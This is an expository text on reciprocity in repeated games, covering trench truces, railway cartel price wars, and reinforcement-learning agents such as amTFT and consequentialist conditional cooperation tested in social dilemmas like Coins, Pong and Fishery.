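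Ashworth estimated that truces occurred in about a third of British tours of trench duty, and elite units were less inclined to observe them. His account also allows for motives other than self-interest, such as sympathy between men living in the same conditions. Surviving records cannot separate these motives from self-interest, since a soldier who pitied the enemy and one who feared retaliation would both have aimed high. No one randomly assigned units to long or short stays opposite the same enemy, as an experimenter would.

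### Price wars on the railways

Cartels leave better records, with prices and quantities that researchers can measure. Robert Porter's 1983 study examined the Joint Executive Committee, a group of railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel operated openly before the United States banned such agreements in 1890. It assigned each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures. A railway that lost traffic still could not be sure whether a rival had secretly cut its price or customers had happened to ship less with it that week.

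Porter analysed weekly data from 1880 to 1886. He used a statistical model to find price shifts that changes in demand and costs could not explain, and estimated which weeks were cooperative and which were part of price wars. Other things being equal, prices were about 66% higher in cooperative periods, and the railways shipped about a third less. The railways fought price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and returned to higher prices each time.

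Green and Porter's theory of price wars predicts this alternation when firms cannot observe each other's prices. Grim trigger does not easily explain it, because cooperation resumed, and neither does a cartel that set the same high price throughout. But new railways also entered the market during these years, and a price war could have been a fight over how to divide the traffic with them. Porter's estimates are therefore stronger evidence that pricing switched between two patterns than of why it switched.

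Glenn Ellison reanalysed the data in 1994 and found some support for the theory's account of what set off the price wars. He also found signs that railways had occasionally made secret price cuts. In the theory's equilibrium, the threat of a price war deters all cheating, so secret cuts would mean that the threat sometimes failed. Margaret Levenstein later studied American bromine producers and found that short, mild price wars fitted the theory of imperfect monitoring, while the most severe ones were part of bargaining over how to share the gains.

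A cartel's records can show that firms punished each other, but not what any of them would have done without the threat of punishment. When the threat works perfectly, nobody cheats or retaliates, so there is no punishment to record. Firms might also keep prices high for other reasons, such as a shared belief about demand or fear of attracting new competitors. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs an outside change in how well firms can monitor each other or how long they expect to compete, and historical records seldom provide one.

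## Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last move, but in a Markov game there may be no such move. For example, a fisher who finds less fish than expected must first work out whether the partner took too much, how much the partner gained by it, and what would count as an equal response. Lerer and Peysakhovich made the first full attempt to solve these problems with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn policies by trial and error. They called their agent, first posted in 2017, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

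### Two policies from self-play

The designer trains two pairs of policies in advance through self-play, in which copies of a learning agent play each other. Agents rewarded with only their own payoff learn to defect, while agents rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs learn to cooperate. Apart from this change of reward, the training is the same as for competitive games.

Lerer and Peysakhovich used two test games. In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 board where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained on their own payoffs learned to take every coin, while those trained on the sum of both players' payoffs learned to take only coins of their own colour.

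The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong with different scoring. A player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so each goal lowers their combined score by 1, and they do best together when nobody scores. The agents learned from the screen's pixels. Those trained selfishly tried to score, while those trained on the sum of both players' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth.

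Neither policy is reciprocal, because each depends only on the current state of the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that even tit-for-tat needs one bit of memory. amTFT keeps its memory outside the neural networks, in two numbers: a running total of what the partner has gained by defecting and the number of punishment steps remaining.

### Measuring a defection

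Suppose Ann uses amTFT and Bob takes an action a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be Bob's expected total payoff if he takes that action and both players follow their cooperative policies from then on, and let c be the action his own cooperative policy would have chosen. Bob's debit for this step is

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

The debit is what Bob gains by departing from cooperation once, assuming nobody retaliates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, it is 5 − 3 = 2 for a defection and 0 for cooperation.

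To estimate the debit, the agent simulates the game forward many times from Bob's actual action and many times from the action his cooperative policy would have chosen, then takes the difference between his average payoffs in the two sets of simulations. This method requires a simulator of the game, Bob's payoff function, and cooperative policies for both Ann and Bob. A neural network could estimate Q directly, but small errors would add up over hundreds of steps.

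Bob's debit measures his gain, not Ann's loss. If he takes a coin of Ann's colour that she was about to collect, she is 3 points worse off, because she loses 2 and misses the 1 she would have had, but his debit is only about 1. That is enough to deter him, since a selfish player will stop defecting if he no longer gains from it, however much it harms others.

### How long to punish

Once the debit exceeds a threshold, Ann's agent switches to its defecting policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. To choose k, it again runs simulations, comparing Bob's payoff if both cooperate from now on with his payoff if both defect for k steps and then cooperate. It picks a k for which the difference is at least α times the debit. The designer sets α above 1 so that Bob loses more than he gained.

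In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule makes Ann's agent defect for at least two rounds after each defection, because one round of mutual defection is too short a punishment at any δ below 1. This is closer to the short mutual punishments from the folk theorem than to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

Coins is an example of how the rule works when no action is labelled as defection. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates expected payoffs by assuming that players who both want a coin are equally likely to get it. Each player averages 0.5 points per coin when both keep to their own colour and 0 when both try to take every coin. If only one defects, the defector averages 0.75 points per coin and the other player −0.25. These payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

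Now suppose Bob takes one of Ann's coins, with α set to 1.5 and a threshold just below 1.

1. The simulations that start from his actual move give him about 1 point more than those in which he leaves the coin alone. His debit is 1, and it crosses the threshold.
2. The punishment must cost him at least 1.5 points. Mutual defection costs him 0.5 per coin, so it has to last for three coins. If the players collect a coin every four steps on average, k is 12.
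3. For those 12 steps, Ann's agent takes coins of both colours. Bob averages 0 per coin if he does the same and −0.25 if he keeps to his own colour, so he also defects.
4. Ann's agent then returns to its own colour. Bob has gained 1 point and lost 1.5.

Ann also loses 1.5 points by punishing Bob, on top of the 3 she lost when he took her coin. She recovers none of this from him, so punishing him benefits her only if it changes what he does later.

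### The theorem

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved, under two assumptions about the game, that amTFT gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate if the agent has exact policies and values.

The cooperative policies must be exchangeable, meaning that if several pairs of policies maximise the total payoff, combining one player's policy from one pair with the other player's policy from another also maximises it. Otherwise two players who both want to cooperate might fail to coordinate, like two people who step aside in the same direction in a corridor.

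The defecting policy must also be a best reply during punishment. If Ann's agent will defect for k more steps and then cooperate, Bob can do no better than to defect for those k steps and then cooperate.

If both assumptions hold, and Ann's agent can always find a punishment that reduces Bob's payoff by more than he gained, Bob's best reply is to cooperate while she cooperates and defect while she defects. If they start by cooperating, they will therefore keep cooperating.

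The proof treats Ann's agent as part of Bob's environment. Bob then faces a single-player decision problem whose state consists of the state of the game and the number of punishment steps left. By the single-deviation principle, it is enough to check that he can never gain by changing one action. He cannot gain during a punishment, by the second assumption. While Ann's agent cooperates, a deviation with debit d gains him d, but the punishment that follows reduces his payoff by at least αd, which is more than d.

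Some Markov games violate these conditions. If one fisher empties the lake, for example, the other has no way to take back the gain. The best-reply assumption can also fail here, because a fisher who knows that cooperation will resume in two years may prefer to leave some fish for then rather than join in the overfishing.

The theorem also assumes that Bob knows when he is being punished. When two copies of amTFT play each other, one may not know that the other is punishing it after a false alarm. Suppose both play the Prisoner's Dilemma, punish for two rounds, and stop counting debits while they punish. Ann's agent wrongly detects a defection in round 1.

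| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| Bob's agent | C | C | D | D | C | D | D |

Bob's agent has no record of having defected, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked attack and punishes in return. The pattern then repeats every three rounds, and each player averages 2, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players get from their alternating retaliation. Avoiding false alarms is therefore more important for amTFT than the theorem suggests.

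### The threshold and the failure of Grim trigger

Neural networks only approximate the best policies, and simulations give noisy estimates, so if Ann's agent punished every positive debit, it would soon punish a partner who was cooperating. The running total and threshold are meant to prevent this.

To see how the choice of threshold matters, suppose Bob always cooperates and the estimated debits are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05 points per step. After 500 steps, the running total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √500, or about 1.1. It would cross a threshold of 1 at some point in about 37% of games of that length, but a threshold of 3 in fewer than 1%. However, the higher threshold would let Bob take three of Ann's coins before her agent reacted. He could not keep taking coins unpunished by spacing them out, because the debits accumulate.

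Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a Grim version, which defects permanently once it detects a defection. In theory it needs no calculation of k and makes the strongest possible threat. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, however, a partner did worse by cooperating with it than by defecting, because its estimates contain errors. Sooner or later the Grim agent mistakes a cooperator for a defector, and from then on it scores against a partner who only hits the ball gently back. A selfish partner who expects this should defect from the start. An amTFT agent makes the same kind of mistake, but it then defects for only a limited time.

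### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared agents using three measures based on average scores in matches between strategies. SelfMatch is a strategy's score against itself. Safety is a strategy's score against the defecting policy minus the defecting policy's score against itself, so it is 0 for the defecting policy and negative for a strategy that defectors can exploit. IncentC is how much a partner gains against the strategy by following the cooperative policy instead of the defecting policy. A selfish partner will prefer cooperation only if IncentC is positive. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) again discuss how to measure a strategy's success in their overview of this line of work, *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas*.

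In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, the measures are as follows.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | −1 | 16 |

Tit-for-tat and Grim trigger score the same here because no player makes mistakes, which is why the Grim version's poor result in Pong is informative.

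Lerer and Peysakhovich report that amTFT cooperates with copies of itself, resists exploitation by defectors and gives its partner a reason to cooperate. The three measures are meant to capture these properties.

Both games remove some difficulties that reciprocators face elsewhere. Each player sees the whole board or screen and their partner's every move, and the damage from one defection is small compared with what the players can gain over the rest of the game. Coins has nonetheless become a standard test. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to test agents who meet different partners in a social network, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses it to test programs written by language models.

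### Teaching a selfish learner

If an agent makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, a selfish partner should learn to cooperate with it. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new agent against a fixed amTFT agent, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff. The new agent learned to cooperate, although the same kind of selfish training had produced defecting policies when both agents were learning.

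When two selfish learners train together, neither has a reason to cooperate until the other reciprocates. A learner facing amTFT has a fixed partner that already reciprocates, so it only has to discover that defection lowers its later payoffs. It does not need a memory for this. If IncentC is positive, a learner that compares always cooperating with always defecting will find that cooperation yields a higher payoff. A high threshold may slow the learning, because the punishment then comes long after most of the defections that caused it.

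Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, obtained a similar result with a simplified form of the switching rule. Their learner used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two PPO agents ended up defecting against each other, for a total of 2 points a round. Against a partner that always used its cooperative policy, the PPO agent averaged 3.7 and the partner 0.7. When the partner switched between cooperative and defecting policies, the total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. The total reached the same level whether the partner's policies were fixed in advance or still being learned during the match.

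The method worked less well in a game that requires more coordination. In CleanUp-Lite, two players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. A player can also zap the other, who is then out of action for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14. The total was 16 when a PPO agent played with the switching partner and 18 when it played with the purely cooperative one, but results varied so much between the five runs that this ranking is uncertain. The switching agent made many more attempts to zap its partner than the cooperative one did. A zapped player cannot clean, so using zaps to teach the partner to cooperate also prevents it from doing useful work.

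### When a selfish owner should choose amTFT

Suppose Ann must choose between amTFT and the defecting policy for an agent that will play Coins, and she cares only about her own points. Suppose also that choosing amTFT instead of the defecting policy changes her average score by the following illustrative amounts.

| Bob's agent | Ann's gain from choosing amTFT |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −40 |
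| Always defects | −16 |
| amTFT | +31 |

Let x be the share of partners who use amTFT. If the others all defect, amTFT is the better choice when

31x > 16(1 − x),

so x must exceed 16/47, or about 34%. If some of the partners cooperate unconditionally, the defecting policy can exploit them, and the required share rises. It is 39% if unconditional cooperators make up a tenth of all partners, and 56% if they make up everyone who does not use amTFT.

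Tit-for-tat is safer than amTFT in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because it loses to a constant defector only in the first round. An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after every punishment, so the defector can keep exploiting it until the match ends. Ann could reduce these losses by raising α, which would lengthen the punishments, but she would then lose more from false alarms. She could also design the agent to stop forgiving a partner who has defected after several punishments in a row.

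The calculation assumes that partners have fixed strategies. If many of them are still learning, amTFT is worth more to Ann than the table shows, because some initial defectors will learn to cooperate. How much she gains from this depends on how long she plays with each partner. An agent that teaches a partner to cooperate and never meets it again gives up payoff while teaching, and the benefit goes to the agents that partner plays with later.

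### Choosing what counts as cooperation

A purely selfish owner could choose amTFT, even though the designer trains its cooperative policy on the sum of both players' payoffs. The main objection to amTFT is that this training seems to build in the goodwill that reciprocity was supposed to replace. But the sum only defines the plan that Ann's agent follows and expects Bob to follow. Whether she should use the agent depends on her own payoff, as in the calculation above.

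The objection is stronger when it concerns information. The designer must know Bob's payoffs to train the cooperative policy and calculate debits. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) note in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that amTFT needs these payoffs during play as well as in training. Bob may have reason to misrepresent them, because if he convinces Ann's designer that he gains very little from taking her coins, her agent will estimate small debits and punish him too lightly.

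The sum also depends on the units in which the designer measures each player's payoff. If Ann's payoffs in Coins are multiplied by ten, the total rises by 10 − 2 = 8 when she takes a coin of Bob's colour, but by only 1 when he takes it himself. Under the "cooperative" policies, Ann would therefore take every coin. Bob would lose 1 point per coin on average, whereas he could have 0 under mutual defection, so the threat of mutual defection would give him no selfish reason to cooperate.

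Lerer and Peysakhovich reply that the largest total is one of several focal points, which are outcomes that each player can expect the other to aim for. When the players' positions are not symmetric, a designer can train the cooperative policy towards another goal, such as a more equal division, and keep the rest of the construction.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when designers use this freedom differently. They trained amTFT agents with two goals, the sum of payoffs and a measure that also penalises inequality, and then paired agents from separate training runs. The agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins. This supports the original results by showing that amTFT agents can cooperate without having trained together.

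The agents did much worse in games where the two goals call for different behaviour. In one such game, two players choose between options B and S in every round.

| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both choosing B gives the largest total, and both choosing S gives an equal division. If Ann's designer prefers the largest total and Bob's prefers the equal division, their agents choose differently in every round and get nothing. Bob earns 0 by choosing S against B when he could have earned 1, so his debit is negative and Ann's agent does not detect a defection. The agents have no way to respond to a partner who is cooperating by a different standard.

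In an asymmetric version of Coins, the opposite error occurred. The players could collect some coins only together, and always doing so gave the largest total but benefited one player more. An agent trained to limit inequality therefore let the disadvantaged player occasionally take other coins. An agent trained on the total sometimes classified such behaviour as defection and punished it.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable goals. When its partner's moves fit a different goal from its current one, the agent draws a new goal at random from its set. It punishes only moves that fit none of its goals. Agents whose sets overlapped came close to the best achievable payoffs. But a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If Ann's agent accepts either outcome in the game above and Bob's accepts only S, they settle on S, and Ann gets 2 a round instead of 4.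 Reciprocity does not solve this bargaining problem between the designers. Since 2 is still better than 0, Ann has reason to be flexible if she expects stubborn partners, and Bob has reason to be stubborn if he expects flexible ones.

### Later reciprocating agents

Several later methods keep the idea of conditional cooperation but drop some of what amTFT requires. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent that learns to reciprocate while it plays, so the designer does not need to prepare separate policies and a switching rule. It led selfish learners to better group outcomes in a two-player game and in five-player dilemmas. According to Morri and colleagues, it does this through an extra reward that depends on how sociable the partner appears to be. The agent is therefore not trained on a purely selfish objective,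 although a selfish owner might still want to use it.

Morri and colleagues remove the need to know the partner's payoffs. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action the agent could take. It then estimates the partner's payoff by using its own payoff function to calculate what it would earn in the partner's position. The cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own expected payoff, and the defecting policy subtracts it.

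With the paper's payoffs and equal weights on the agent's and Bob's rewards, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 in a round where the agent expects Bob to cooperate, and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If the agent expects him to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating is worth more under the cooperative policy in both cases, which is why the PPO agent could exploit that policy and why the agent using it also needs a rule for switching.

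Unlike amTFT, this agent switches to defection in response to its own losses instead of Bob's gains. It keeps a running total of how much less it earns than it would if Bob cooperated. The total can never fall below zero, so Bob cannot build up credit by cooperating and use it to defect later. When the total crosses a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps. This is simpler than matching the punishment to Bob's gain, but the designer has to choose a length that suits the game.

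Putting oneself in the partner's position works only if the two positions are similar. Morri and colleagues require both players to have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order, though the payoff values may differ. In one of their tests, copies of the cooperative agent reached full cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. A buyer and a seller, or a fisher and a factory that pollutes the lake, would not meet this condition. An agent in such a pair needs another way to learn what its partner wants, or a rule for reciprocating that does not require knowing what the partner wants.

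## Consequentialist conditional cooperation

*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduces consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), a reciprocal strategy for games in which an agent can see its own rewards but not its partner's actions. The agent cooperates while its total reward so far is high enough compared with what it could expect from a cooperative partner, and defects otherwise. The strategy is called consequentialist because the agent judges its partner only by results. During play, the agent needs neither the partner's actions nor the partner's payoffs, although the designer still trains the cooperative policy on both players' rewards, as for amTFT.

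### A threshold for the agent's own reward

Let ρCC be the agent's long-run average reward per step when both players follow their cooperative policies. Let ρCD be its average when it cooperates and the partner follows the defecting policy. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)ρCC + αρCD,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the agent's leniency. The agent follows its cooperative policy when its average reward so far is above T, and its defecting policy otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, ρCC is 3 and ρCD is 0, so an α of 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.4.

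Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner always follows its cooperative policy, both players' average payoffs converge to those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent with an average payoff below T, the partner's average payoff is at most what it would get from mutual defection.

The proof of the first guarantee assumes that the agent never loses by mixing its two policies against a cooperator. Its average payoff therefore eventually rises above T, whichever policy it has been using. Its total payoff then rises further above the threshold until a run of bad luck is unlikely to bring it back below, and from then on the agent always cooperates. The second guarantee holds because an agent whose average payoff stays below T always defects. The defecting policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner can do no better than to defect too.

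Both guarantees require the game to be reward-ergodic, which means that the long-run average reward from any pair of policies does not depend on the starting state. A fishing game in which one player can permanently empty the lake is not reward-ergodic. Once the lake is empty, an agent earns nothing even if its partner cooperates, so its low reward is not evidence of defection. The rule can still work when a permanent but unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor. In that case, an agent that can observe both rewards can compare them with each other instead of with a fixed threshold.

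The assumption about mixing policies may also fail. Suppose players cooperate by walking to the left side of a room and defect by walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer address this with two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent follows each policy for longer.

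### What the guarantees leave open

Bob does better by always cooperating with a CCC agent than by always defecting, but he may do better still by cheating occasionally. Suppose Ann's agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.2. Bob can defect in just under a fifth of rounds without pushing its average payoff down to 2.4, so the agent keeps cooperating and he averages almost 3.4 instead of 3. A smaller α would let him cheat less often but cause more false alarms in games with random rewards.

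Bob can also cooperate early and defect later, because the agent averages its payoff over the whole game. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, he can defect 25 times in a row before the average falls to 2.4. If he knows that the game will end after round 125, he earns 425 points this way, instead of the 375 he would get by always cooperating, and the agent never retaliates.

A partner who has defected can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". If Bob defects in round 1, Ann's agent defects in round 2. If Bob cooperates in round 2, the agent earns 5, which raises its average to 2.5, so it cooperates again in round 3. This compensates the victim, as does the scheme for making amends in the theory of renegotiation.

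Two CCC agents may fail to recover from a mistake, since the first guarantee applies only when the partner always cooperates. Suppose both use α = 0.05, so T = 2.85, and Ann's agent defects by accident in round 1. Bob's agent retaliates in round 2, after which both have an average of 2.5. Both then defect and earn 1 per round, so neither average ever rises above the threshold again. With α = 0.2, they would both cooperate again in round 3. The risk is greatest at the start of a game. After 20 rounds of cooperation, one accidental defection no longer brings the other agent's average below 2.85.

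### Thresholds for games of limited length

Bad luck may leave an agent with little reward over a few steps even when its partner cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore use a threshold that changes at every step.

1. The agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperative policies, and another batch in which its cooperative policy meets a defecting one. In Fishery and Coins, each batch contained 32 games.
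2. For each step t, it finds a low percentile q of its total rewards in the cooperative games and the average of its total rewards against the defector.
3. The threshold for step t is (1 − α) times the percentile plus α times the average.
4. The agent defects if its actual total is below the threshold and cooperates otherwise.

The percentile allows for random rewards, different starting positions and small differences between cooperative policies from separate training runs. With a higher q or a lower α, the agent detects defectors sooner but more often mistakes cooperators for defectors.

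If the agent wrongly starts defecting against a steady cooperator, it usually goes back to cooperating soon, because defecting earns it more than cooperating would and brings its total back above the threshold. CCC also needs less computation during the game than amTFT, which has to estimate the consequences of the partner's actions as they play. A CCC agent's designer can calculate all the thresholds in advance.

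### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite shores of a lake, each on its own 5 × 5 grid, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish appear at random on both sides, swim across and become mature. An agent catches a fish by walking over it, earning 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one.

Suppose there is one fish from each side and the agents catch every fish they try to. If both leave young fish alone, each gets 3 points. If both take young fish, each gets 1. If only Bob takes them, he gets 1 + 3 = 4 and Ann gets 0. These payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Ann never sees Bob defect. She only notices that few mature fish arrive, which could also be bad luck.

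In the theory of private monitoring, a selfish player who is sure of the partner's cooperation should dismiss a signal that suggests defection. A CCC agent reacts to the signal anyway because its designer fixed the rule in advance, so a partner who defects cannot count on the agent to dismiss the evidence.

The agent takes much longer to detect small, steady cheating than outright defection. Suppose mature fish arrive independently at random, and the agent uses the settings from one of the paper's examples, q = 10% and α = 0.05. If Bob takes every young fish, the agent starts to defect once about 2.3 mature fish should have arrived and none has. If he takes one in ten, the agent's expected total falls below the threshold only after about 600 fish.

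Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme. Agents trained selfishly caught every fish they could, while those trained on the sum of rewards left young fish for the other side. In 22 test matches, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them fully. In a tournament of 1,000-step games between agents from separate training runs, CCC agents also did well with each other and gave their partners a reason to cooperate.

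These results show that an agent can reciprocate without observing its partner's actions, at least when outcomes reveal defection fairly quickly. But the partners either followed fixed policies of full cooperation or full defection or used CCC themselves, so the experiments did not include a partner that learned to take as many young fish as the threshold allowed.

### Pong with random losses

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared CCC with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, using the 18 pairs of policies from their earlier work. They added a risky version, in which a player who concedes a goal loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, instead of always losing 2. The expected loss and the scorer's 1 point stay the same. The table shows the results in points per game.

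| Strategy | SelfMatch, ordinary | Safety, ordinary | IncentC, ordinary | SelfMatch, risky | Safety, risky | IncentC, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures. In the risky game, a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting against CCC but still lost 2.5 by defecting against amTFT.

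CCC fails in the risky game because its evidence of defection arrives too late. A defector scores about 12 goals a game against a cooperator. In the ordinary game, the victim loses 12 points from the first six goals, which takes a CCC agent well below its threshold. In the risky game, the probability that six goals cause no loss is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For all 12 goals it is 28%, so in more than a quarter of games an agent that responded only to its own losses would never retaliate. If the agent cooperates until its first loss, the defector scores about seven of the 12 goals before the agent reacts.

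The agent may also overreact to accidents. In the ordinary game, it can make up for an unlucky loss of 2 points by scoring twice. After an unlucky loss of 20, it would need about 20 goals to recover, so it might defect for the rest of the game against a partner who meant to cooperate. Both problems weaken the partner's reason to cooperate.

An amTFT agent has neither problem, because it evaluates each action by its expected effect, which is the same in both versions of the game. A longer game would also help CCC, because the first loss comes after ten goals on average, which is most of a 12-goal game but a small part of a 120-goal game. Peysakhovich and Lerer relate detection time to the randomness of rewards and to how long the game takes to settle into its long-run pattern. An impatient or short-lived partner may be gone before CCC detects a defection.

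### Results, expected effects and intentions

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between the two agents with a random dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money by choosing one of two dice. One die usually gives an equal split and the other usually gives an unequal one, but each can produce either result. A CCC agent would treat the player as a defector after any unequal split, while an agent that judges by expected effects would consider only which die the player chose.

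The original experiment, *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), had one player choose and roll one of three dice, which favoured a selfish, an equal or a generous division of $10. A second player could then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost. Of the 30 people in this second role, 11 responded only to the outcome, 14 to both the outcome and the choice of die, and none to the choice alone. The other five always gave the roller the full $9. A selfish outcome lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with an equal one, while choosing the selfish die instead of the equal one lowered it by $1.47.

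Peysakhovich and Lerer cite this as evidence that people rely on consequences more than they should. But the game had only one round, so a selfish player had no reason to reward or punish anyone. In repeated games where players saw their partners' intended moves, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) estimated in *It's the thought that counts* that more than two-thirds of players used strategies that did not depend on the outcomes. Cooperation there returned to the level of games without errors.

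Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, found a similar difference using two dice. When participants could reward or punish the roller, 14 of 31 considered the choice of die and 14 considered the outcome. When they could keep the roller for another round or switch to someone new, 24 of 31 considered the choice of die and only 8 considered the outcome. Martin and Cushman had predicted this because intentions are better evidence of future behaviour than accidents.

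An agent does not always have such evidence. In Fishery it sees only results, but in risky Pong it sees every goal, so waiting for a loss wastes information. Morri and colleagues' 2026 agent combines the two approaches. Like CCC, it reacts to its own losses, but it calculates them from the rewards it expects after each of its partner's actions. It should therefore react to goals in risky Pong before any loss appears, but it could not play Fishery, where it cannot see what its partner does.

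### One free-rider in a group

Punishing a defector by withholding cooperation also hurts everyone else in the group. Boyd and Richerson studied this problem in large groups, but it arises in small ones too. Suppose five players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a common project, and every contribution gives each player 0.4 points. If everyone contributes, each earns 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. A player who stops contributing saves 1 and loses 0.4, so the free-rider earns 1.6 and the other four earn 0.6 each.

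If one contributor withdraws in protest, the free-rider loses 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 gained by free-riding. The three remaining contributors also lose 0.4 each, so innocent players bear three-quarters of the harm. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* attributes the decline of cooperation in groups of three or more to this problem.

A CCC agent in this game also could not tell from its own reward who defected. Suppose four CCC agents play with one free-rider. A lone contributor earns 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so with α = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. The contributors average only 0.6, so all four eventually stop contributing and everyone earns nothing. With α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.52, and they keep contributing indefinitely despite the free-rider.

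Morri and colleagues restrict their agent to two players because with two players it is clear whom to blame and punish. They also describe a 2020 method by Jacq and colleagues. Its agents mostly avoided exploitation by a standard learner, but they produced cooperation only when several of them played in the same game. This fits the example above, in which one player's withdrawal is too weak to deter free-riding but two players' withdrawals reduce the free-rider's payoff by 0.8.

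Players can target free-riders more precisely if they also interact in pairs. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups of about 39 people contributed to a common good and then played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more to the common good after both neighbours had defected against them. The group game had not changed, but players could now punish a free-rider without also hurting the rest of the group.

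### Followers who match a leader

Eccles and colleagues took a different approach, using learning agents. They placed one selfish learner, the innovator, in a group with several imitators. The imitators try to be as helpful or harmful to others as the innovator is, rather than copy its moves, because copying would be of little use when the players are in different places.

To measure helpfulness, an imitator learns to predict its own future reward from the innovator's situation and action. The niceness of an action is

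n = Q − V,

where V is the imitator's expected reward before it knows what the innovator will do, and Q is its expected reward afterwards. The imitator adds up the niceness of past actions, with less weight on older ones. It then loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own total and the innovator's. In Coins, the learned measure gave an average of −0.35 for taking a coin of the wrong colour and nearly 0 for taking one's own.

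One of the five-player games was Cleanup, a larger version of the river-cleaning game CleanUp-Lite. Groups with imitators removed much more waste and earned much more than groups of selfish learners. In a typical game, the innovator periodically cleaned the river and several imitators followed. When Eccles and colleagues grouped copies of a trained innovator without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped contributing. The innovator had apparently learned to cooperate because the others matched it, not because it had acquired a lasting habit.

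The other five-player game was Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to a patch that players have stripped bare. Eccles and colleagues measured how far through the game the average apple was collected, as a fraction of the game's length. Even harvesting would give 0.5, but selfish learners scored 0.1 because they stripped the patches early. Groups with imitators harvested more sustainably and earned more.

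These experiments avoid the hardest part of the free-rider problem by having only one innovator. In the five-player project above, the four followers match the innovator exactly, so it earns 1 point if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't. This gives it a selfish reason to contribute. With several independent free-riders, the followers would have to decide whom to match, and each free-rider would have less influence on the group. The experiments therefore show that a group of reciprocators can get one selfish learner to cooperate, but they don't show that a single reciprocator could do this with a group of selfish learners.

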